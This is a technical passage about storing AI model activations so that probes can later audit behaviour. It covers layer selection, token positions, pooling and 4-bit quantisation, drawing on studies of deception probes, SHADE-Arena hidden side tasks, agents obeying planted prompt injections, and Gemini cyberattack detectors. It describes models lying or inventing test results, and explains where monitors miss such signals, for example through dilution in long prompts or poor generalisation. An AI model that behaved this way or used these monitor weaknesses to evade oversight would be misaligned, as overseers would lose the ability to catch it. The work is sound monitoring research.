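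Two of the four kinds fit a separate probe to each layer and average the scores, leaving out any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or higher (guessing would give about 0.69). All six layers passed in every final probe, with a worst loss of 0.51, so each layer carried some usable information about falsehoods. The main comparisons treat the six layers as one ensemble, so they don't show how much keeping only one layer would reduce accuracy.

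The other two kinds read the layers jointly. The early-fusion covariance (EFC) probe joins the six activations at each token and measures how the combined values vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that uses attention first across tokens and then across layers. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents may be pursuing a hidden side task, all four kinds had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3:

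| Test on Kimi K3 | Linear probe per layer | Small neural network per layer | Joint probes (EFC and axial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| BashArena | 0.73–0.85 | 0.73–0.85 | 0.97–0.99 |

BashArena is a similar test with longer episodes, and its ranges cover three wordings of a question the model was asked. These gaps are large, but they do not isolate the value of combining layers. Some or all of the gain may come from extra tokens, because the joint probes read every token of the final exchange and the per-layer probes read only one. The joint probes are also much larger, with millions of parameters on Kimi K3 compared with about 43,000 for the six linear probes together.

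These results are also hard to apply to a log because the method depends on text added to the transcript. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and took the difference between the probe's two scores. An ordinary log has no activations for the added question, so staff would have to add it to the old transcript and run the model again.

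### Whether one depth serves every behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns deception or harmful requests. A company looking for unnamed behaviours also needs to know whether other properties become readable at similar depths. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) covers a wider range, with 493 combinations of a model and a concept. For each, it identifies a "handoff" layer, where it begins deleting the concept to test its probe. This layer was in the last 15% of the model in 109 cases (22%). Another way of choosing the handoff gives substantially deeper layers on average. A middle layer may still contain an early trace of these concepts, but these results are a good reason to include a late layer in any sweep.

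Evidence for a single behaviour may be spread over several layers. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) let a probe learn which tokens and layers to use. Their method combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layer vectors into a single input for a linear classifier. They compared three ways of combining: fixed pooling (a mean or maximum), a gate that learns a weight for each item, and a larger self-attention network. The scores below are F1 scores for detecting toxic prompts in the ToxicChat dataset. F1 balances recall against the share of flags that are correct.

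| Model | Fixed pooling | Learned gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on a different dataset | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

Learned selection helped on all three models, and the advantage of self-attention over fixed pooling grew from 11 points to almost 20 when the training data came from a different source. Where and how a probe reads the activations therefore matters. But the scores don't show how much of the gain comes from having many layers, because all three methods select tokens and layers together, and the number of trained parameters on Llama also rises from about 3,000 to 35 million.

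The gate's weights say more about depth. For layer summaries $v_0, \dots, v_{28}$, where $v_0$ comes from the token vectors before the first layer, the weights are

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{\tanh(w \cdot v_\ell)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{28} e^{\tanh(w \cdot v_k)}}.$$

The gate spread its weight over layers 17 to 28 on toxic prompts, but on harmless prompts it favoured the last two layers and, to a lesser extent, $v_0$. Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that safety information is distributed across the network. But part of that spread is built into the gate. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no layer can receive more than $e^2/(e^2+28)$, or 21%, of the total weight, however informative it is. The formula does not explain why the pattern differed between toxic and harmless prompts, so that difference is better evidence that depth matters. An ablation would be needed to show what a log loses without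 the layers the gate favoured.

Relative depth seems to carry over from one model to another. In his main experiments, Sinha used layer 20 of 28 in the Qwen model, then chose layer 23 of 32 in Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B to match that relative depth, without searching for a better layer. Probes that predicted which attacked agents would obey reached AUROCs of 0.853, 0.896 and 0.912. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same six relative depths for all nine models. They chose their training settings on one Qwen model and checked them on two others, with four kinds of probe each. The settings were the best or second-best option in seven of the eight checks.

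The probes did not transfer between models, so each model needed new ones trained on its own activations. If the company replaced its model in May, it could keep logging the same relative depths. But to compare cases of invented test results from March and June, it would need a separate probe for each model and labelled examples from both.

### When a probe fails at a kept layer

A layer can contain the relevant information even when a probe performs poorly on it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes on three kinds of deception from outside their training data and obtained AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. New probes trained on labelled examples of each target, using only 100 principal components of the same activations, reached AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original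 probes had learned directions that did not generalise.

Sinha found a similar problem at layer 20. A probe trained to separate unsafe cases from all others mostly detected whether the agent had seen planted instructions, and it scored only 0.672 at predicting which of the attacked agents would obey them. At the same layer, training the same kind of probe on attacked agents alone raised the score to 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. A classifier that read only the visible text scored 0.855, so this particular behaviour would not justify an activation log.

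More layers do not reliably fix poor generalisation either. With full access and the most training data, the probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. For some types of lie, more access made the result worse. Before paying to store another layer, a company should therefore label some examples of the behaviour its probe missed and retrain the probe on the layer it already stores.

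### Choosing the layers

A company can choose its layers by measuring how well each one serves a varied set of known behaviours:

1. Record all layers for a labelled sample of conversations. The behaviours should range from surface features of the text to judgements about what the model knows.
2. Train a probe for each behaviour at each layer, with several random seeds. Measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate per conversation, on conversations of a different kind from the training data.
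3. Start with the layer that has the highest average recall.
4. Find the behaviour that the chosen layers serve worst, and add the layer that most improves it.
5. Try removing each earlier choice. If the worst recall does not fall, drop that layer.
6. Repeat the last two steps until the storage budget runs out or no layer helps.

When several layers score almost equally, staff can keep the shallowest. The table below gives invented recall figures for four behaviours at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

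| Behaviour | Layer 24 | Layer 40 | Layer 56 | Layer 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives weapon instructions | 85% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Invents a test result | 40% | 75% | 78% | 80% |
| Switches language mid-reply | 80% | 55% | 35% | 20% |
| Is about to refuse | 20% | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| **Average** | **56%** | **70%** | **66%** | **61%** |
| **Worst** | **20%** | **55%** | **35%** | **20%** |

Layer 40 has the highest average recall, and its lowest recall on any behaviour is also higher than any other layer's. If the company can store two layers, the best pair is 24 and 72, even though they have the two lowest averages. Using the better of these two layers for each behaviour keeps recall at 80% or above, whereas recall with the best pair that includes layer 40 falls to 60%.

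The procedure starts with layer 40. Language switching then has the lowest recall, so the procedure adds layer 24. Upcoming refusals now have the lowest recall, at 60%, so it adds layer 72. With all three layers, the lowest recall is 80%, and it stays at 80% without layer 40. The removal step therefore drops layer 40, which cuts storage from 49.2 TB to 32.8 TB a day and lowers recall on weapon instructions by only five points.

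With a table like this one, staff could also check every combination. Eighty layers form 3,160 pairs and about 1.6 million sets of four, which a computer can compare quickly when each comparison only looks up numbers. Staff need the stepwise method if they want to train joint probes, because every set of layers then needs its own training run. Adding one layer at a time until there are four takes at most 314 runs per behaviour, plus a few for the removal step.

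### What the chosen layers can miss

The procedure protects only behaviours that somebody thought to include. Suppose nobody had thought of language switching. On the other three behaviours, three pairs of layers have a worst recall of 80%, and the pair with the best average is 40 and 72. The company would choose that pair and later find only 55% of language switches, when it could have found 80% with layers 24 and 72. Staff can estimate this risk by leaving out each known behaviour in turn, choosing layers based on the other behaviours, and measuring recall on the omitted one. The estimate will be too optimistic if the unnamed behaviours differ more from the known ones than the known ones do from each other.

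Some behaviours may be readable only by combining depths. Suppose layer 30 records whether the tests passed, and layer 60 records whether the reply will say that they passed. Suppose also that the layers in between have overwritten the first record. Call the two records $A$ and $B$. A false report, $Y$, is a mismatch between them. If passes and failures are equally common, and false reports are equally likely in both directions, then

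$$I(Y;A) = I(Y;B) = 0, \qquad I(Y;A,B) = H(Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the whole uncertainty about whether the report is false. Either record alone reveals nothing, and the two together settle the question. A log that keeps only one of the two layers cannot separate false reports from honest ones by these records. A linear probe on both layers would fail too, because it adds up a score from each layer and cannot test whether the two disagree. Staff would need a non-linear probe that reads both layers together. If layer 60 still carried the earlier record, which the residual stream makes possible, that layer would be enough by itself.

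A learned mixture of layers, such as Meyoyan and Del Corro's final vector, is riskier to store than a few separate layers. It takes only 16,384 bytes per conversation in the running example, but its weights come from training on one labelled behaviour, and nobody can recover the individual layers from it.

A company can reduce the risk of having logged the wrong layer by also storing an average vector for each of the 80 layers in every conversation. This takes 1.31 TB a day, about 8% of the space needed to keep one layer for every token. When someone identifies a new behaviour, staff could search these averages for the layer that best reveals it, provided that the behaviour is strong enough to detect after averaging over 1,000 tokens. They could then start logging that layer in full, but would have only its averages for past conversations.

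## Which token positions to keep, and what pooling them loses

Even at a single layer, the running example's log takes 16.4 TB a day. A company can shrink it by keeping the vectors for only some tokens, or by pooling the vectors or probe scores of many tokens into one vector or score. Selection keeps exact vectors but loses any behaviour that shows up only on the discarded tokens. Pooling includes every token but can hide a short event in a long conversation.

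The table gives the storage needed for each selection of token positions, at one layer and 2 bytes per number. The figures are for an assumed 1,000-token conversation with five user messages, five replies and two tool calls. The replies make up half the tokens, and each sentence has 20 tokens.

| Positions kept | Vectors per conversation | Size per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 1,000 | 16.4 TB |
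| Every reply token | 500 | 8.19 TB |
| One token per sentence | 50 | 819 GB |
| Five marker tokens before each reply | 25 | 410 GB |
| The token before each tool call | 2 | 32.8 GB |
| The last prompt token | 1 | 16.4 GB |

### The case for each position

The last prompt token comes immediately before the model's reply. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the activation at this position, so this single vector can reflect what the user asked for and, to some extent, what the model is about to do. But if the model invents a test result 300 tokens into its reply, this vector can show at most that the model was likely to do so.

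Keeping every reply token avoids that problem, because the log includes the tokens in which the model makes the claim. But this only halves the log, and staff can no longer see how the model represented the user's words as it processed them.

Saving activations only at turn boundaries takes much less storage than saving them at every token. Chat software inserts a short run of marker tokens between each user message and the reply. These markers are the same in every conversation, so their activations are convenient to compare because any differences come from the context. Saving them at every turn can let staff see in which turn a conversation changed.

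The token before an agent's tool call is the last position at which to read the state that produced the call. Sinha took activations there in each step of three-step episodes. His probes predicted up to two steps ahead that an agent would obey planted instructions, the longest lead possible in three steps. Part of the accuracy came from recognising tasks. When he put all cases of each user task in either the training or the test data, the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.795, and a text classifier's fell from 0.855 to 0.780. He also cites work that predicts from similar activations whether an agent needs a tool at all, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 and no attacker present. A probe at this position may therefore partly detect that some call is coming.

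This position has a worse flaw when the model invents test results without calling the test tool, because there is then no token to keep. The log would hold vectors only from conversations in which the tests ran.

Keeping the last token of each sentence covers the whole conversation without anyone predicting where a behaviour will appear. That token comes after all the others in the sentence, so its activation can reflect the full statement. The log would hold one vector for a one-sentence false claim.

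### A test of where to look

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of choosing positions. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes an activation in a short paragraph, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph. Each description takes about 130 generated tokens, so it is impractical for an auditor to generate one for every position. Earlier work chose positions by convention. One project used only the last position before the answer, and another used eight evenly spaced positions.

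Torrielli and colleagues described every token position to find out which were worth reading, producing 4.7 million descriptions from four open models. Two of their four datasets, OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust, contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the model's input. The third, Liars' Bench, contains honest and lying replies, and the fourth comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Another language model read each description by itself and judged whether it was about the threat in that dataset.

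They then tested whether information that took less computation to obtain could have picked out the relevant positions. They computed 13 signals from the model's processing, such as its uncertainty about the next token, the disagreement between its attention heads, and the change in the activation from one token to the next. Adding weighted pairs of these signals brought the number of candidates to 247. One baseline chose positions at random, and another used only a token's position and the transcript's length. A third, the structure ranker, also used whether the token belonged to the system message, a user message, a marker or the reply. The last two were logistic regressions trained on the judge's labels for four-fifths of the transcripts and tested on the rest.

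The structure ranker had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, although it needs no access to the model. The next table gives an auditor's success rate from reading descriptions at only 5% of positions, as a percentage of the success rate from reading every position. Success means finding at least one relevant description.

| Dataset | Positions with a relevant description | Success with structure ranker | Success with random choice |
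|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 13–25% | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Secret words | 16–30% | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Tensor Trust | 68–86% | 100% | 100% |
| Liars' Bench | 1–2% | 81.3% | not stated |

Requiring three relevant descriptions instead of one lowered the structure ranker's figure to 78.5% for OpenPromptInjection and 56.8% for the secret words. An auditor who wants several pieces of evidence from each conversation therefore needs a larger budget.

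Signals from the model's processing were particularly weak when the budget was very small. In seven of the ten combinations where relevant positions were uncommon, the token that the strongest signal ranked first never had a relevant description. It was often the opening token or a delimiter, where a few activation coordinates are very large almost regardless of the input. One bad choice among hundreds of tokens barely changes AUROC, but a log that keeps one token per conversation would consist entirely of such choices. These tokens can also distort averages. The opening token's large, nearly constant activation adds an offset that shrinks as the conversation gets longer, so staff should probably leave it out of the average.

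The results also suggest what a log loses when it drops the prompt. In OpenPromptInjection, positions inside the planted text were 13 to 66 times as likely to have a relevant description as positions in the rest of the same message. Evidence of the secret words was spread more widely. Descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions, although it appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts. With Llama-3.3-70B, they named it more often for tokens in the user message (21%) than in the reply (15%). On Liars' Bench, two-thirds of the positions with relevant descriptions for that model were in the system message. But most of these came from conversations whose system message told the model to lie, so the descriptions may reflect the instruction and not the lie itself.

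On Liars' Bench, descriptions for boundary markers were relevant 3.6% and 4.2% of the time on the two models tested, compared with 0.9% and 2.2% for the input text before them. This supports keeping the markers, although any one marker would still usually reveal nothing about a lie.

A deployment log can't simply adopt the structure ranker, because the ranker learned from labels where each dataset puts its threat, and an unnamed behaviour has no labels. No fixed signal can replace it either, since planted instructions tended to occur where uncertainty about the next token was low and a withheld word where it was high, and a rule that suits one does worse than random choice on the other. The transcripts were short, with medians between 74 and 264 tokens, and a probe might find information that a description leaves out. In the running example, the 5% budget would keep 50 vectors per conversation,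 the same as one per sentence. For an unnamed behaviour, spreading the saved positions evenly over all parts of the chat seems safer than using a rule tuned to known threats.

### Five ways to pool

Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of a conversation with $n$ tokens, and let $z_t = w \cdot x_t + b$ be a linear probe's score there. The simplest ways to combine the scores are the mean and the maximum:

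$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t, \qquad z_{\text{max}} = \max_{t}\, z_t.$$

A moving average gives more weight to recent tokens. It starts at $m_0 = 0$ and follows the rule

$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the newest token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The pooled score is the highest $m_t$ in the conversation, so one isolated high score counts for less than several in a row.

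Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. A small neural network turns each activation into a vector $y_t$. The probe then computes a relevance $r_t = q \cdot y_t$ and a value $v_t = p \cdot y_t$, where $q$ and $p$ are learned weights, and takes the average

$$A = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{r_t}\, v_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e^{r_t}}.$$

A probe can have several such heads, each with its own $q$ and $p$, and add up their results.

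A rolling-window probe computes the same kind of average over $k$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

$$R = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} e^{r_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} e^{r_j}}.$$

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses windows of ten tokens. Its other new design, MultiMax, has no window and sums the highest $v_t$ from each head.

### Pooled vectors and pooled scores

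A log can pool scores or it can pool vectors, and this affects which probes staff can use later. With a plain average and a linear probe, both orders give the same answer:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(w \cdot x_t + b\right).$$

The left side is the probe's score on the mean vector, and the right side is the mean of its scores on the tokens. If the company stores one mean vector of 16,384 bytes per conversation, it can train a linear probe next year and get the same mean score, apart from rounding, as it would from all 1,000 activations. A probe that puts each activation through a neural network before averaging still needs each token's activation.

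A stored maximum can be used only with the probe that produced it, because which token scores highest depends on $w$. Storing the largest value of each coordinate does not solve this. Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later probe adds the coordinates. Each token scores 1, but the vector of largest values is (1, 1), which scores 2, more than either token. Maxima of SAE latents are easier to reuse, because each latent has a fixed direction that staff can interpret later.

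With attention pooling, the log could store the weighted average of the activations themselves, and any later linear probe could score it. But the weights would still depend on the behaviour the attention was trained to detect. Attention trained on requests for weapons might give almost no weight to a sentence about software tests.

Averages over short blocks are more flexible. If the log stores the mean vector of every ten tokens, a later linear probe can score each block and take the highest score. This requires 100 vectors per conversation, or 1.64 TB a day, a tenth the size of the one-layer log.

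### Pooling as tokens arrive

A server can update a mean, a maximum or a moving average after each token and then discard the activation. Attention pooling looks harder, because every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. But it changes them all by the same factor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that the server needs only two running numbers per head, the current average $A_n$ and the total $Z_n = \sum_{t \le n} e^{r_t}$. When the next token arrives, it computes

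$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{r_{n+1}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{e^{r_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta\,(v_{n+1} - A_n).$$

Suppose the weighted average so far is 0.2 and the total weight is 2. A new token has a value of 0.9 and an unnormalised weight $e^{r}$ of 8. The total weight rises to 10, the new token's share is 0.8, and the average becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.76. Recalculating from all the tokens gives the same result, (2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.9)/10 = 0.76. In practice the server stores the logarithm of the total weight $Z_n$, because the total itself can grow too large for the number format. A rolling window needs a little more memory to hold the scores of the last ten tokens and the highest result so far.

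The same update works for whole vectors if $x_{n+1}$ replaces $v_{n+1}$, and staff can merge the resulting averages later. Two turns with averages $A$ and $A'$ and totals $Z$ and $Z'$ have the joint average $(ZA + Z'A')/(Z + Z')$. For a plain mean, the totals are token counts. A log with one mean vector per turn therefore contains everything in a log with one mean vector per conversation, and also shows which turn each vector came from.

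### How an average hides a short event

Suppose a probe scores ordinary tokens at zero on average, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Ten relevant tokens, about the length of a short false claim, score higher by $s$. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, those ten raise the mean by $10s/900{,}000$, while the noise in the mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{900{,}000}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

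$$\frac{10s/900{,}000}{\sigma/\sqrt{900{,}000}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{900{,}000}}\cdot\frac{s}{\sigma} \approx 0.01\,\frac{s}{\sigma}.$$

When we take the maximum, the relevant tokens only need to exceed the highest noise value. Among $n$ independent noise values, the highest is usually below $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or about $5.2\sigma$ for 900,000 tokens, so the relevant tokens usually stand out once $s$ exceeds this level.

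The next table shows how strong the ten tokens must be for a probe to catch half of the cases while flagging 0.1% of harmless conversations.

| Pooling | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 9.8σ | 293σ |
| Maximum over single tokens | 3.3σ | 4.5σ |
| Maximum over ten-token block means, with the relevant tokens in one block | 1.3σ | 1.8σ |

For the long prompt, the maximum catches half the cases at a strength of only 4.5σ, because favourable noise on just one of the ten tokens is enough. At 5.2σ it would catch more than 90%. Blocks can detect weaker signals because they average out noise without adding many irrelevant tokens. If the ten tokens were split evenly between two blocks, the required strengths would rise to 2.3σ and 3.2σ, still about 30% lower than for single tokens in both columns.

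Real noise is neither independent across tokens nor normally distributed. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so averaging removes less noise, but there are also fewer independent chances for noise to raise the maximum. The maximum becomes much less reliable, however, if harmless tokens occasionally get extreme scores, as those in an odd line of code might.

The mean works better than the maximum for behaviours that affect the whole conversation. If a flattering tone raised all 1,000 scores by 0.2σ, the mean's signal-to-noise ratio would be 6.3, and at the same false-alarm rate it would catch about 99.9% of cases, compared with about 0.3% for the maximum. A company that doesn't yet know what it will look for can't tell which kind of pooling it will need.

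### Long prompts in the Gemini study

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows the same tradeoff in practice. The probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short. They made long test prompts by combining requests with code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

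For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also set the threshold on validation data, which contained only short prompts, and treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as costly as a missed attack. The results on long prompts were:

| Probe | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
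| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling window (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Mean pooling missed nearly every attack, as expected from the dilution arithmetic. The moving average and MultiMax found nearly all of them, but each depends on a few high scores, and a very long harmless prompt has many positions where one could occur. The rolling window kept both missed attacks and false alarms low without being trained on any long prompts.

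Attention pooling can dilute the relevant tokens even when it scores them highest. For ten relevant tokens to receive half the total weight among 900,000, each needs about 90,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, so its $r_t$ must be 11.4 higher. In a 1,000-token conversation, a gap of 4.6 is enough. Training on short prompts therefore does little to teach a probe the larger gap.

Training on long prompts fixed the problem, so attention pooling can work at this length. But it raised the training cost 22-fold, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. A company that stored only pooled vectors could not train this way on its old conversations, because the training needs the activation of every token.

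These miss and false-alarm rates depend on the probes' thresholds as well as their designs. When the researchers gave missed attacks less weight in setting the threshold, the selected probe's misses rose from 3.03% to 9.96% and its false alarms fell from 1.23% to 0.37%. The linear probe was also poorly tuned. On a separate group of public datasets, its median AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. Its 99.13% miss rate therefore probably overstates how many attacks a good mean probe would miss, but the attention probe, which was not poorly tuned, also missed most attacks.

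Pooling mattered less on short prompts, which are closer to the running example's 1,000-token conversations. The mean-pooled probe missed 13.69% of short attacks, the attention probe 9.98% and the selected probe 8.58%. The selected probe still raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, which would produce 7,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

Conversations that began harmlessly and turned malicious over several turns were harder to detect. The mean missed 63.32% of them, and the selected probe missed 26.25%. The moving average missed only 5.41% but flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so these figures are a poor guide to what better-trained probes could do. They do suggest that poor pooling can lose evidence well before a conversation reaches 900,000 tokens.

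### Sentences in reasoning studies

Averaging within each sentence avoids most of this dilution. If ten tokens of a 20-token sentence are relevant, the signal-to-noise ratio of the sentence's mean is 2.2 s/σ, more than twice that of a single token. Researchers studying reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, have also used sentences to discover behaviours they had not defined in advance.

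Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged activations over each sentence of nine models' written reasoning. They chose sentences because single tokens seemed too fine a unit and paragraphs too coarse, and they assumed that each sentence would involve one to three kinds of reasoning. They then trained SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents on the averages, so that each latent had to represent a broad kind of reasoning step. To name each latent, a language model read 100 of the sentences that activated it most and 100 random sentences from the same group.

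The lists of behaviours became more useful as the number of latents increased, but most of the gain came by 10 to 20 latents. For one model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a human-written label. The categories were also stable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained that model's SAE five times with different random seeds, an average of 93.3% of latents had a close match in another run. They compare this with about 30% for large SAEs in earlier work.

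Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, split a model's reasoning into steps at its delimiters and kept only the activation of the delimiter after each step, instead of averaging over the step. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the unlabelled steps from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems. When GPT-5 labelled the steps afterwards, the latents most active for reflection (checking earlier work) and for backtracking (switching to another approach) formed two neighbouring clusters, separate from the latents for other steps.

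Zhang and colleagues also tested whether these directions affected the model's behavior. Weakening the reflection direction reduced the number of reflection steps on a set of competition problems from 90.5 to 58.6, and strengthening it raised the number to 166.9. One vector per step had therefore preserved something the model uses. Other directions corresponded to response length and the model's confidence. However, the researchers had decided in advance to look for confidence, and they found those directions by searching for latents that made the next token more predictable.

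Neither study compares a sentence's average with its final token, so it is unclear which is better to log. The delimiter's success is more surprising because Torrielli and colleagues found some delimiters useless. A company should check its own model before relying on them. An average is safer if it leaves out tokens with extreme coordinates.

Both studies found behaviours that are common in mathematical or exam-style reasoning. Ten conversations with an invented test result would contribute perhaps ten of the running example's 50 million daily sentences. An SAE with 15 latents learns the directions that explain the most variation, so it would be very unlikely to use one for those ten sentences. The sentence vectors might still contain evidence of the behaviour, and staff with one example could search for similar vectors. Discovering the behaviour without an example would require finer grouping.

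### Which queries survive

The table applies these results to the four queries. "Yes" means that the log keeps the relevant kind of evidence, not that a detector will be accurate enough for a rare behaviour.

| What the log keeps | Counting | Searching | Discovering | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply token | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the trace is only in the prompt | Within and between replies |
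| One token or mean per sentence | Yes | Yes | Mainly common behaviours | Between sentences |
| Marker tokens before each reply | If the trace lasts until a marker | If the trace lasts until a marker | If the trace lasts until a marker | Between turns |
| The token before each tool call | Only behaviours that involve a call | Only behaviours that involve a call | Only behaviours that involve a call | Between calls |
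| The last prompt token | Requests and early intentions | Requests and early intentions | Requests and early intentions | No |
| One mean vector per conversation | Widespread traces | Widespread traces | Widespread traces | No |
| One probe's maximum score | That probe's behaviour | No | No | No |

Pooling degrades ordering queries first. A log with one vector per sentence or per turn can't order events within that sentence or turn. With one mean vector per conversation, the other three queries still work for widespread behaviours, but the only information left about order is whatever hints the activations themselves contain, and a probe would need labelled examples to learn those.

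It is also hard to tell from one pooled record how often something happened. The maximum is the same whether the model made one false claim or six that left equally strong traces, and the mean can be the same for six weak traces as for one strong one. For behaviours it already has a probe for, the company can store the token position of each maximum in another 4 bytes. With two probes, it could then tell which of two events left its strongest trace first, but not how often either occurred.

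If the company keeps transcripts, it can still recover the order of events in the text, such as the test tool's error and the model's later claim of success. But to tell whether the model overlooked the error or represented it internally and claimed success anyway, staff need activations from token positions between the error and the claim.

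## Keeping whole vectors in fewer bits or fewer dimensions

Once a company has chosen its layers and token positions, each vector it keeps takes 16,384 bytes, for 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each. The company can shrink the vector by storing each number in fewer bits or by storing fewer numbers. Either way, the log still has one record per token, so staff can later train new probes on it and see where in a conversation a behaviour occurred.

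### Rounding to 4 bits

Quantisation rounds each number to one of a few evenly spaced levels. In the simplest version, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, use as their starting point, every token gets its own step size $s$. With $b$ bits per number,

$$q = 2^{b-1}-1, \qquad s = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{q}, \qquad \hat{x}_j = s \cdot \text{round}(x_j/s).$$

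The log stores the whole number $\text{round}(x_j/s)$ for each coordinate, plus $s$ once per token. At 4 bits, $q$ is 7, so the whole numbers run from −7 to 7.

This works badly when one coordinate is much larger than the others. Suppose an activation has only four numbers: 0.9, −1.2, 2.1 and 70. The step is 70/7 = 10, so the first three numbers round to zero. In real models, a few coordinates, or channels, have very large values on nearly every token.

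The remedy is to standardise each channel first. Staff measure the channel's mean and standard deviation on a sample of traffic, then subtract the mean from every value and divide the result by the standard deviation. The table shows what both methods do to the same four numbers.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | −1.2 | 2.1 | 70 |
| Decoded after plain rounding (step 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
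| Channel's mean and standard deviation | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 66 and 4 |
| Standardised | 0.9 | −1.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Stored whole number (step 0.3) | 3 | −4 | 7 | 3 |
| Decoded after standardised rounding | 0.9 | −1.2 | 2.1 | 69.6 |

The only error left is 0.4 in channel 4, a tenth of that channel's standard deviation. The log stores each channel's mean and standard deviation only once, so a vector in the running example takes 4,096 bytes plus 4 for the step. One layer then takes 4.1 TB a day instead of 16.4 TB.

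Standardising doesn't help with a token that has an outlier of its own, such as the opening token of a conversation, because one extreme value still sets the step for the whole vector. If a strange behaviour came with an extreme value in a normally quiet channel, the log would keep that value and lose much of the rest of the vector.

Losing small values in this way does more harm than random error of the same size. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the residual stream at one layer while the model was running, and compared this with adding equally large random noise. The models kept far more of their ability to copy and look up earlier text with the noise than with the rounding. At 4 bits, rounding turns any value below a fourteenth of the largest into zero. In the layer inputs they measured, the largest value was 7 to 47 times the root mean square, so at the top of that range, rounding zeroes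 everything smaller than 3.4 times the root mean square.

They also found that an average measure can understate what rounding removes. They rounded the inputs to every layer of four models, after a rotation that spreads out the outliers. At the best settings, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10–23%. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that only it knew as one that all four knew. These figures don't apply to a log, because logging rounds a copy of the activation and doesn't change the model's computation. But they are a good reason to test a storage format on rare cases as well as on its average error.

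### A study of compressed activation stores

The most direct evidence on storage comes from Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, a single-author study of how compression affects SAEs. Yeung saved activations from GPT-2 small, which has 768-dimensional vectors, and from Pythia-1.4B. He then converted the same saved activations into each storage format and ran two tests:

- In the frozen-SAE test, he trained an SAE on the original activations, ran it on both the original and the compressed versions, and measured how closely each latent's strengths matched.
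- In the retraining test, he trained a new SAE on the compressed activations. He counted a latent of the original SAE as re-found if some latent in the new one had a correlation above 0.9 with it on the same held-out text.

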